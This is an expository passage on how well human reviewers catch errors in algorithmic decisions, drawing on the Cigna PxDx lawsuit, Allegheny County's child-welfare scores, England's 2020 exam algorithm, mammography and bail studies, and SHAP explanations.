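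Policyholders sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the PxDx algorithm. The judge rejected this argument in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna's reading would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and the judge found that this conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

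The policyholders have not won their case. The judge was deciding only whether the suit could continue, and for that purpose took their allegations about the use of PxDx as true. The judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to coverage. Three of the six plaintiffs also lost the right to challenge PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that their insurance claims never went through it and those plaintiffs offered no evidence in reply. In the surviving claims, the policyholders allege that Cigna breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms and broke California's unfair competition law.

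In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed that May, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim before approving a denial. Even if that is right, the doctors had little information that the software had not already used. They could catch a malfunction in the matching by repeating the comparison, but not a claim whose diagnosis code left out the reason for the test, because that reason would be in the patient's file.

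In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx works from a list that people wrote, not from a model fitted to past claims, but a doctor who signs its denials without reading them would be no better able to catch a model's errors than the list's.

By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed 29 October as the date for the policyholders' request to proceed as a class action. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided whether the 1.2-second figure is correct.

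### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Reviewers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had much more to go on than a score. The county runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse or neglect, where call workers decide whether to "screen in" a call (send it for investigation) or screen it out. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score, and it later discovered that a fault had been feeding wrong inputs into the calculation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, comparing call workers' decisions with and without an error in the score, because it would have been unethical to give them wrong scores on purpose.

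The tool used two models. For each child, one estimated the probability that the authorities would remove the child from home, and the other estimated the probability of another call about the child. The software converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score for any child on the call. If any child's score for removal from home reached 18, the software also labelled the call a "mandatory" screen-in. The worker could still screen the call out with a supervisor's approval.

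The live database queries wrongly returned zero for some counts and yes-or-no indicators, so the calculation could leave out part of a family's history with the welfare system. Other inputs differed only because records change as a case develops. For instance, the county may identify a different person as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the score each call should have had and compared it with the one shown. Most were the same or very close.

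The tool displayed neither its inputs nor an explanation, but the workers had the information from the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded calls that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that were linked to an investigation already under way. That left 11,802 calls covering 27,575 children's records.

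| Calls compared | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Score shown 11–15, recalculated score higher | almost 60% |
| Score shown 11–15, all other calls | around 30% |

Workers followed wrong mandatory labels somewhat less often than mandatory labels overall. The overall rate of 66% includes the wrong labels, so the rate for correct ones must have been a little higher. More than half of the calls with a wrong label still went to investigation.

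Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low. When the score was too high, there was no such clear pattern except at the top of the scale. A likely reason is that a worker who opens the records can find the troubling history that the software dropped, but may find nothing as definite to show that a score is too high.

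The later investigations support the workers' judgement. Among the calls they screened in with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators accepted the family for services in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, and in 15% of the other cases. The workers also took the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they screened in 58% of the calls that would have qualified for a mandatory label. Afterwards they screened in 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

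These figures are not strictly catch rates, because the recalculated score is what the models should have produced, and the child's actual situation may differ from it. A worker who accepted a wrong mandatory label may have heard something on the phone that justified an investigation anyway.

The study is good evidence that the workers used information other than the scores, but weaker evidence that they could tell when a score was wrong. Families whose scores were too low had worse histories than other families with the same displayed score, so workers who ignored the scores and decided entirely from the call and the records would still have screened those families in more often.

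De-Arteaga and colleagues worked from past records, so they could not vary the conditions to find out which mattered. They thought access to the original records probably helped, as did the workers' experience of making these decisions before the tool existed. They left open whether staff who joined later would do as well. They were also unsure whether displaying the tool's inputs would have helped workers spot the false zeros or led them to trust the summary and stop opening the records.

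### What one signature covers

A fault like Allegheny's is easier to find across many cases than in one. A worker who sees a zero in one family's data has no reason to suspect an error, since many families have no history with the welfare system. A monthly table of the share of zeros in each input could have revealed a problem with the database queries.

A manager who signs off a run works from tables like these, often with test results and a few individual cases attached. Each item reveals some faults better than others.

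| What the manager sees | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | The software has paid everyone twice | Errors that are small or cancel out |
| Changes since the last run | A fault that began this month | A fault present in every run so far |
| Outliers | A payment of £40,000 instead of £400 | A wrong amount within the usual range |
| Rates for each subgroup | A jump in refusals among older applicants | A jump in a group that has no row in the table |
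| Test results | A new version gets known cases wrong | An error in a kind of case that the tests leave out |
| A sample of cases | A common error | A rare error |

Suppose an agency pays £40 million a month to 100,000 people, an average of £400 each, and a fault makes 200 of the payments wrong by £300. If all 200 are too high, the total rises by £60,000, or 0.15%. Normal variation in the number of claimants can easily change it by more. If half are too high and half too low, the total does not change. A manager who investigates only changes of 1% or more would miss the fault unless it overpaid more than 1,300 people by £300 each. A list of outliers may also miss the errors, because a £400 payment that is wrong by £300 becomes £100 or £700, and both are ordinary amounts.

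Reading a sample of files is a more direct check, but only 0.2% of the payments in the run are wrong. A random sample of 100 files has about an 18% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the agency would have to read about 1,500 files. That takes 150 hours at six minutes each, and it helps only if the reviewer recognises the error.

The manager is much more likely to find the errors with a good guess about where they are. Suppose the fault affects only the 2,000 people who changed jobs during the month, so that one in ten of them has a wrong payment. If all the errors are overpayments, the group's average payment rises by £30, or 7.5%. That would stand out in a table with a row for job changers, but a table by age, sex and region might show nothing unusual. A random sample of 30 files from the group would have about a 96% chance of including a wrong payment.

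Case review has the opposite weakness. If the agency spread its files evenly among 80 officers, each would receive two or three of the month's 200 wrong payments. An officer might correct them all and still think they were unrelated. No one can see that the mistakes have the same cause until someone counts the overrides.

Before approving a new version of a model, a reviewer needs to compare it with the old version on the same cases. Suppose the new version at the benefits office cuts the number of errors in 12,000 past cases from 240 to 120. It may have corrected 120 errors and introduced none, or corrected 200 and introduced 80. If it introduced 80, then 80 people who would have had a correct decision now get a wrong one. The two versions would disagree on only 280 cases, so officers could read them all in 28 hours. This would show the manager what kind of applicant is worse off, but it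 would not reveal errors that both versions share.

Some proposals would require someone outside the organisation to check each product before release. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, reviews a proposal by the law professor Jennifer Oliva for US health insurance, where a recent survey found that 84% of insurers use AI or machine learning. States would require companies that sell coverage algorithms to have them validated before use and monitored afterwards, much as regulators treat high-risk medical devices. Specialised state offices would employ data scientists, biostatisticians and health researchers to do this. These specialists would supply expertise that a manager at an insurer may not have, but an algorithm can pass their tests and still wrongly deny a particular patient coverage.

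The manager also needs a way to act on what the tables show. If the manager can only release or hold the whole run, stopping 200 wrong payments means delaying 99,800 correct ones, and most managers would release it. Software that can split the run lets the manager hold back payments to the 2,000 job changers, have officers check them, and pay everyone else on time.

### England's exam grades in 2020

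England's 2020 exam results show that a run can look sound while many individual results are in dispute. In March, the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. Ofqual explains how it replaced them in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, which it published that August as a provisional account. Pupils usually take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18, and A levels decide many university places.

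For each subject, teachers submitted the grade that each student would most likely have achieved and ranked the students. The exam boards then used a model that Ofqual had chosen to predict how many students at each school would receive each grade, based on the school's past results in that subject and any change in how well its students had done in earlier exams. The ranking determined who received which grade. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both the current entry and the past data, the model put more weight on the teachers' grades.

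The teachers' grades alone would have raised the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, which would have been unfair to students with stricter teachers.

The model's results looked reasonable in the summary figures. The share of A-level grades at A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019, and 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teachers' grades. In tests on 2019 data, the model came within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual also compared demographic and socio-economic groups and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

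But a student who needed an A for a university place and received a B counted towards the 96.4%. Almost 40% of all grades were lowered, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*, and most of these counted too. The tests had the same weakness, because A level has only six pass grades and a margin of one grade either way covers half of them for a student in the middle. The test data also came from a year of normal exams, so the tests could not measure how reliable the teachers' rankings would be in 2020.

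Whether the grading appears biased depends on what the grades are compared with. The EDPS reports that the lowered grades disproportionately affected students from disadvantaged backgrounds. This does not necessarily contradict Ofqual, which asked whether the process had introduced bias. A model that reproduced an existing gap between groups from earlier years' results would pass that test, even though disadvantaged students lost more relative to the grades their teachers had given them.

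The model's use of a school's past results caused problems for individual students. If nobody at a school had recently earned an A* in a subject, and the current students had no better record in previous exams than earlier students, the model would predict few or no A* grades there, however good the top-ranked student was. A person who read that student's coursework and mock exam could have seen that the calculated grade was implausible. The problem was not visible in the national figures, because a few such students at each school hardly affect them.

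Head teachers were best placed to spot such cases, but they could not see the results in time. They knew what they had submitted, but not which grades the model would give their students. When Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of centre* (2020) went out on 27 July, the deadline for submitting grades and rankings had passed and the exam boards were already standardising. Technical experts from across the sector had helped to test possible models in April and May, before teachers had submitted any grades for 2020.

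People outside Ofqual could have judged the method, but they had little access or power. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, and according to the EDPS, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. The external advisory group could not change anything either. Ofqual had both the data and the power to change the method, but it had also chosen the model and considered steady national results critical to fairness.

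Ofqual could have asked people to review the most doubtful cases before release. About 3.6% of the calculated grades differed from the teachers' by two or more grades, which is 3,600 in every 100,000. At six minutes each, reviewing those 3,600 would have taken 360 hours, although judging a student's work fairly might take longer. In December 2020, months after the grades became public, Ofqual published *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, an attempt to identify the students for whom the model was unreliable.

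The correction applied to everyone. Ofqual and the other regulators had to abandon their algorithms because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review*. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used broadly similar methods, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. Students in England received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated grade, as FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports. This restored the grades that the model had lowered, but it also let every student keep a calculated grade that was too high, and it produced the large rise in national results that Ofqual had built the model to prevent.

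## How often reviewers miss errors or add new ones

Sending doubtful results to a person, as Ofqual could have done with the most disputed grades, improves them only if that person corrects more errors than they add. If we leave out wages and delay, this means the catch rate must be more than (1 − e) ÷ e times the false-override rate, where e is the software's error rate. The ratio of catch rate to false-override rate therefore has to exceed about 2.3 when the software is wrong in 30% of cases, 5.7 at 15%, 49 at 2% and 99 at 1%. The officers in the worked example have a ratio of 80, which is enough at 2% but not at 1%.

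The officers in that example are hypothetical. Most of the evidence on real reviewers comes from radiology, recruitment and bail hearings, and it rarely shows both how often the same reviewers miss errors and how often they add new ones.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Research on automation bias began in aviation and later moved to software that advises doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies a 2023 experiment as the clearest measurement of this bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions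 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The third column is the catch rate. The second gives the false-override rate, because a reader who misjudges a mammogram despite a correct suggestion must have departed from it. Inexperienced readers have a catch rate and a false-override rate of about 20% each, while very experienced readers have a catch rate about 2.6 times their false-override rate. With 30% of the suggestions wrong, that ratio must be at least 2.3 for a reader to match the 70% score of someone who copied every suggestion. Only the very experienced group beat that score.

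Radiologists often differ by one category on the same image, so a false-override rate near 20% is weak evidence about officers who read payslips. The figures also compare results after right suggestions with results after wrong ones, so they don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the same readers would have rated correctly without any suggestion.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with a commercial product in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from England's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with AI. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median share of these that readers recognised fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. The fixed order of the two rounds is a weakness in the design, but it can hardly explain this fall, since a second look at the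 same images should improve performance if it has any effect.

The set also contained 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked as suspicious. Readers did better on these with AI, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, in which the software marked three areas with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on the image when they read it alone, but only two did so with AI. The low scores may have reassured them. A false alarm with a modest score can therefore be fairly harmless, but when the software misses a cancer, the reader has no mark on the screen to question.

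Eye tracking showed that on cancers the software had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 when unaided. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, treats the eye-tracking data as the explanation for why readers missed these cancers. That seems too strong, because a drop of about 6% in fixations is small relative to the fall in sensitivity. Readers may also have looked at the right spot and then dismissed it. Taib and colleagues present their work as a pilot, and the software had got nearly half of its cases wrong.

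Two other small studies also found that inexperienced readers are easier to mislead. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. When the software raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports automation bias in 36.1% of the cases where the researchers had altered the AI's suggestion, and the least experienced readers were the most susceptible. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists took part, and the researchers moved 30% of the suggestions by a single category so that the errors looked plausible.

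Radiologists can follow wrong suggestions this often and still do better with AI than without it, as long as the software is usually right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* used 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and found that readers distinguished cancers from healthy cases better on average with AI support. Pesapane describes another study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Both studies compare radiologists who have AI with radiologists who don't. An organisation deciding whether to keep a reviewer needs to know instead how the software performs with and without the reviewer.

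### Why rare errors are harder to notice

The software was wrong in 30% of the scored cases in the 2023 experiment and 47% in Taib's. A reviewer at work may see one error in 50 or 100 cases, and would probably catch a smaller share of errors than participants in the experiments did.

Writing about visual search in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School points out that readers miss a larger share of diseased cases when disease is rarer. Wolfe gives the example of a screening population in which 0.4% of people have the disease. If software removed half of the cases from the readers' queue, the rate among the rest would still be only 0.8%, and Wolfe does not know whether readers would behave differently. This research is about rare disease, so applying it to rare software errors is an inference, though a natural one.

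Rare errors would be harder to catch even for a reviewer who never tires. Suppose an officer notices something odd in 60% of wrong proposals and in 5% of correct ones. If 30% of proposals are wrong, a proposal that looks odd has an 84% chance of being wrong, and the officer should override it. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 11%. An officer with no other information should then approve the proposal, so the catch rate drops from 60% to zero without any lapse of attention. The officer could open the payslip to check, but about nine in ten such checks would confirm that the software was right, and people who get that result all day tend to stop checking.

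For this reason too, a catch rate from a test with many planted errors is probably higher than reviewers would achieve in ordinary work. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reported in June that banks have begun to worry about their own staff overlooking the mistakes of models that are right most of the time.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Better software could in principle lead to worse decisions if people check less when they expect fewer errors. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this possibility and then tested it on recruiters.

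In the model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good. The software gives a signal s between 0 and 1. For good candidates the signal has the density a·s^(a−1), which leans towards 1, and for bad candidates it has the mirror image of that. The number a measures the software's precision. If p is the share of good candidates in the pool, the chance that a particular candidate is good is

p·s^(a−1) ÷ [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

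The recruiter can examine the candidate and get the answer right for certain, at a cost C, measured as a fraction of the value of a right decision. The examination is worth its cost only when the chance lies between C and 1 − C. Otherwise the recruiter follows the software.

In this example, half the candidates in the pool are good and C is 0.1. With a = 2, the software alone would be right 75% of the time. The recruiter examines 80% of candidates, and 1.0% of the final decisions are wrong. With a = 3, the software alone would be right 87.5% of the time, but the recruiter examines only 41% of candidates, and the share of wrong final decisions rises to 1.6% even though the software is better.

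This recruiter is better off with the better software because the saved effort is worth more to them than the extra errors. They are following Chow's reject rule, with their own effort as the penalty for rejection. The employer is worse off only if an error harms it more, relative to the effort of checking, than it harms the recruiter. Such an imbalance is usual in a benefits office, where the person who may lose a home over a wrong refusal is the claimant, not the officer who approved it. The model also assumes that examining a candidate always gives the right answer, so it overstates the value of the lost checks.

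Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and pick out candidates whose mathematical ability was above a certain level. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured that ability, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters had no software, and each of the others had a tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The instructions stated how accurate the recruiter's tool was, and more accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20. The analysis covers the last 32 applications, after a practice phase, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

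| Software | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

The difference in time is clear and supports the idea that people with better advice put in less work. The difference in accuracy between the two imperfect tools is one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's main result comes from a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On that scale, recruiters with the weaker tool did better, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

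Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more hopeful about the time result. Collins also notes that the instructions described the two tools in different words as well as with different percentages, so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile, because recruiters followed the weaker tool only about 53% of the time yet were almost exactly as accurate as it was. To do that, they must have caught about 95% of its errors, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time without help.

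Collins draws a different lesson from the table, which matters more for an approval gate. Recruiters who used the better tool were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. Their mistaken overrides therefore outnumbered their corrections by about 11 in every 100 applications. Even the recruiters with perfect predictions, who had read that the tool was almost always correct, departed from it in about 15% of cases and were wrong every time. Experience protected radiologists from bad suggestions, but recruiters who reported considerable experience in recruitment gained less from the perfect tool than the others did, because they were more inclined to trust their own judgement over it.

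### Judges who override risk scores

The best evidence on mistaken overrides in real work comes from bail hearings. In many US courts, judges see a risk score and a recommendation when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or arrest for a new crime. Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

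A judge who overrides the algorithm may disagree with it about a defendant's risk, or may only be more lenient than its threshold. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed. If a judge releases 80 defendants in 100, the researchers compare the misconduct among those 80 with the misconduct that would have followed if the judge had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct is the same in both cases if the judge is only more lenient, and lower under the judge's choices if the judge is better at spotting risk.

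Some of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores will be people this judge kept in jail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Angelova and colleagues used this to look at how misconduct changes from strict judges to lenient ones, who release nearly everyone with a low score. They then extended that trend to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone with a low score. The results held across several ways of drawing the trend and several definitions of misconduct.

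On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the study covered only 62 judges, so the 10% who beat the algorithm amount to about six people.

These six or so judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified them by counting overrides. They had similar experience and politics to the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference was how they used information that the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' release decisions from recorded data alone. The skilled judges made better decisions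 than the model predicted for them, so the other information they considered must have helped. The less skilled judges made worse decisions than the model predicted for them, which means that the extra information made their decisions more erratic.

Several findings may help explain the less skilled judges' mistakes. These judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also reacted to unrelated cases. After one of them heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, that judge's release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points over the following work periods. In a survey, the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race, while the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

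Public pressure does not seem to fix this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior. This is a problem for the argument that a gate works because it makes someone answerable, since being answerable to voters changed how often these judges overrode the algorithm without improving their decisions.

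By contrast, a randomised trial elsewhere, covering 1,891 cases, supports keeping the judge. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024) report that showing judges a risk assessment did not make their cash bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the assessment followed it 70% of the time.

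The two findings can both be true. The trial evaluated the algorithm's recommendations unchanged, and the algorithm recommended cash bail more often than necessary. Angelova and colleagues measured how well the algorithm ranks defendants by risk, after matching its threshold to each judge's release rate. An algorithm can rank people well and still have a badly placed threshold, and then the easier remedy is to move the threshold. The courts also used different algorithms, and either result could reflect the quality of the one that court used.

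Judges as a group show little automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in the available studies that judges rely too heavily on algorithmic scores, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing recommendation weakened over time. Defendants' age, marital status and employment each predicted a more lenient sentence there than the tool had recommended, while black defendants were more likely to receive a longer one.

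### Hiring managers and students

Managers who overrule a hiring test seem to make the same mistake as most of the judges. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An earlier version of the paper reported 131 workplaces and found that workers stayed in their jobs about 15% longer once the test was in use. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who more often overruled the test made worse hires.

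How long a worker stays is a narrow measure of a good hire, and managers may reasonably have wanted something else. But if they overruled the test mainly because they knew something useful about the applicants, their hires should have stayed at least as long.

In medicine, departures from guidelines may be unjustified or well informed. Angelova and colleagues cite research finding that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more about medicine.

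Sele and Chugunova (2024) studied what happens when people can adjust a recommendation. In their experiment, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The two estimates were nearly identical, and the students knew both sources were equally accurate on average.

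When students had to use the model's estimates unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust the estimates, the share rose by seven percentage points. An override button may therefore help an organisation get its staff to accept new software, even if the overrides don't improve accuracy.

In this experiment, the students' adjustments made the predictions modestly less accurate, though the effect was not statistically significant for the model's estimates alone. More worrying for anyone relying on reviewers to catch serious errors, the students were less likely to adjust an estimate when its error was large, and moved it by less when they did, according to the researchers' summary in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*.

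A likely reason is that the students had only a short profile. A misleading profile distorts both the model's estimate and the reader's judgment, so the worst estimates look sensible. The call workers in Allegheny County were in a much better position to spot bad estimates because they could open the original records.

### Pooled results from hundreds of experiments

Two meta-analyses by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combine the results of many experiments, give an idea of the net effect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers only generative AI and had 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October. AI agents did most of the work for *AutoAnalysis*, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at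 each stage.

Experiments measure performance in different ways, such as by accuracy, speed or a quality grade. To combine their results, both analyses use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for experiments that have few participants. If officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.35 means that accuracy is 3.5 points lower.

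| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helps people, but on average a person working with AI does worse than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding standard, because the better one is identified from the results, whereas an organisation has to choose beforehand and may choose wrongly. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include a measurement of the AI alone, so its figure of −0.35 rests on less than a tenth of the results.

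Some combinations did much better than these averages and some much worse, so neither average is a forecast for a particular office. The I² statistic estimates the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. It is 97.7% for the −0.23 average and 93.8% for the −0.35 average.

The 2024 analysis found that whether combining people with AI helps depends a good deal on which is better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = +0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made performance worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software, and cite as an example an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks.

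| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate at identifying birds and spotting fake reviews. Reviewers who were better than the AI at identifying birds raised its accuracy by 17 points, but reviewers who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews lowered it by four.

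The type of task matters too. In the 2024 analysis, combining people and AI reduced performance on decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27). It may have improved performance on tasks such as writing or drawing (g = +0.19), but that result could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but it compared different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

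The newer analysis is of little use for judging the benefits office's formula or a pretrial risk score, because it includes only experiments in which people worked with generative AI and excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids. The older analysis is the closer match for a risk score because it mostly covers fairly simple classifiers from before today's large language models, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The newer analysis is more relevant to an office that has a language model read claims and propose decisions.

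Margondai and colleagues also describe how quickly AI has overtaken experts on well-defined tasks since 2023. If the same happens with routine claims, more reviewers will, like the people who judged hotel reviews, have the final say over software that is better at the job than they are.

### From joint work to approving and rejecting

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an officer does at an approval gate. When the software is better than people, the −0.54 is the comparison an office needs, because it measures the effect of giving a person the final decision instead of letting the software act alone. When people are better, the +0.46 understates the value of a gate, because it measures the gain over people alone and not over the weaker software.

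Most experiments also differ from approval gates in that participants answer every case themselves, with the AI's answer as advice, instead of approving a proposed decision. This difference seems to matter. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges in Kentucky changed their bail decisions when the state added recommendations to the risk predictions they already had, although the predictions stayed the same. Officers who approve proposals will probably override less often than people who only receive advice. They would then catch fewer errors but also spoil fewer correct results, and it is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

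Experiments also tend to be short, include many errors to catch, and give participants little information beyond what the software has. A tired officer on the 200th file of the day is likely to do worse than the participants, while one who can call the applicant's former employer may do much better. An office can't tell from a laboratory average which kind of reviewer it has.

The effect of review also depends on what happens after a rejection. The judges and recruiters replaced the software's decision with their own, so each mistaken override became a wrong result. Suppose instead that an officer can only approve or reject a proposal, and that a colleague then works out each rejected claim from the documents and gets 2% of them wrong. If the officer rejects 40% of the wrong proposals and 5% of the correct ones, the final catch rate is about 39% and the final false-override rate is only 0.1%.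 The ratio is about 390, more than enough for review to reduce errors even when the software errs in just 1% of cases. But at that error rate, the colleague would have to redo about 640 of the month's 12,000 claims, including some 590 that the software had decided correctly.

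## How explanations of model drivers are produced and what they leave out

Feature attribution, which an officer at the benefits office might see, is only one of several methods for explaining what drove a model's output. These methods can explain the same output differently, and a single loan application is enough to compare them.

A hypothetical lender gives applicants a risk score from 0 to 100 and refuses anyone who scores above 30. One man scores 40. His credit file lists an unpaid debt of £3,000, and he started his job three months ago. An otherwise identical applicant with no debt and a long-standing job would score 10. The debt alone would raise that to 20, and the new job alone would raise it to 14.

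### Shapley values and SHAP

Suppose a model adds 10 points to an applicant's risk score for a debt alone, 4 for a new job alone, and 30 for both, because it gives debt more weight when the applicant is new to a job. An explanation that gives each input a single number has to divide the extra 16 points between the debt and the new job.

The usual way to attribute a model's score to its inputs comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses it as the basis of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The calculation needs the model, the applicant's data and a baseline to compare them with. The software starts from the baseline, switches in the applicant's values one at a time, and records how far each one moves the score. Since the result depends on the order,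 the software averages over all possible orders.

| Order | Debt adds | New job adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| New job first | 40 − 14 = 26 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 18 | 12 |

The reviewer sees a list or bar chart with the debt at +18 and the new job at +12, which add up to the 30-point rise. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

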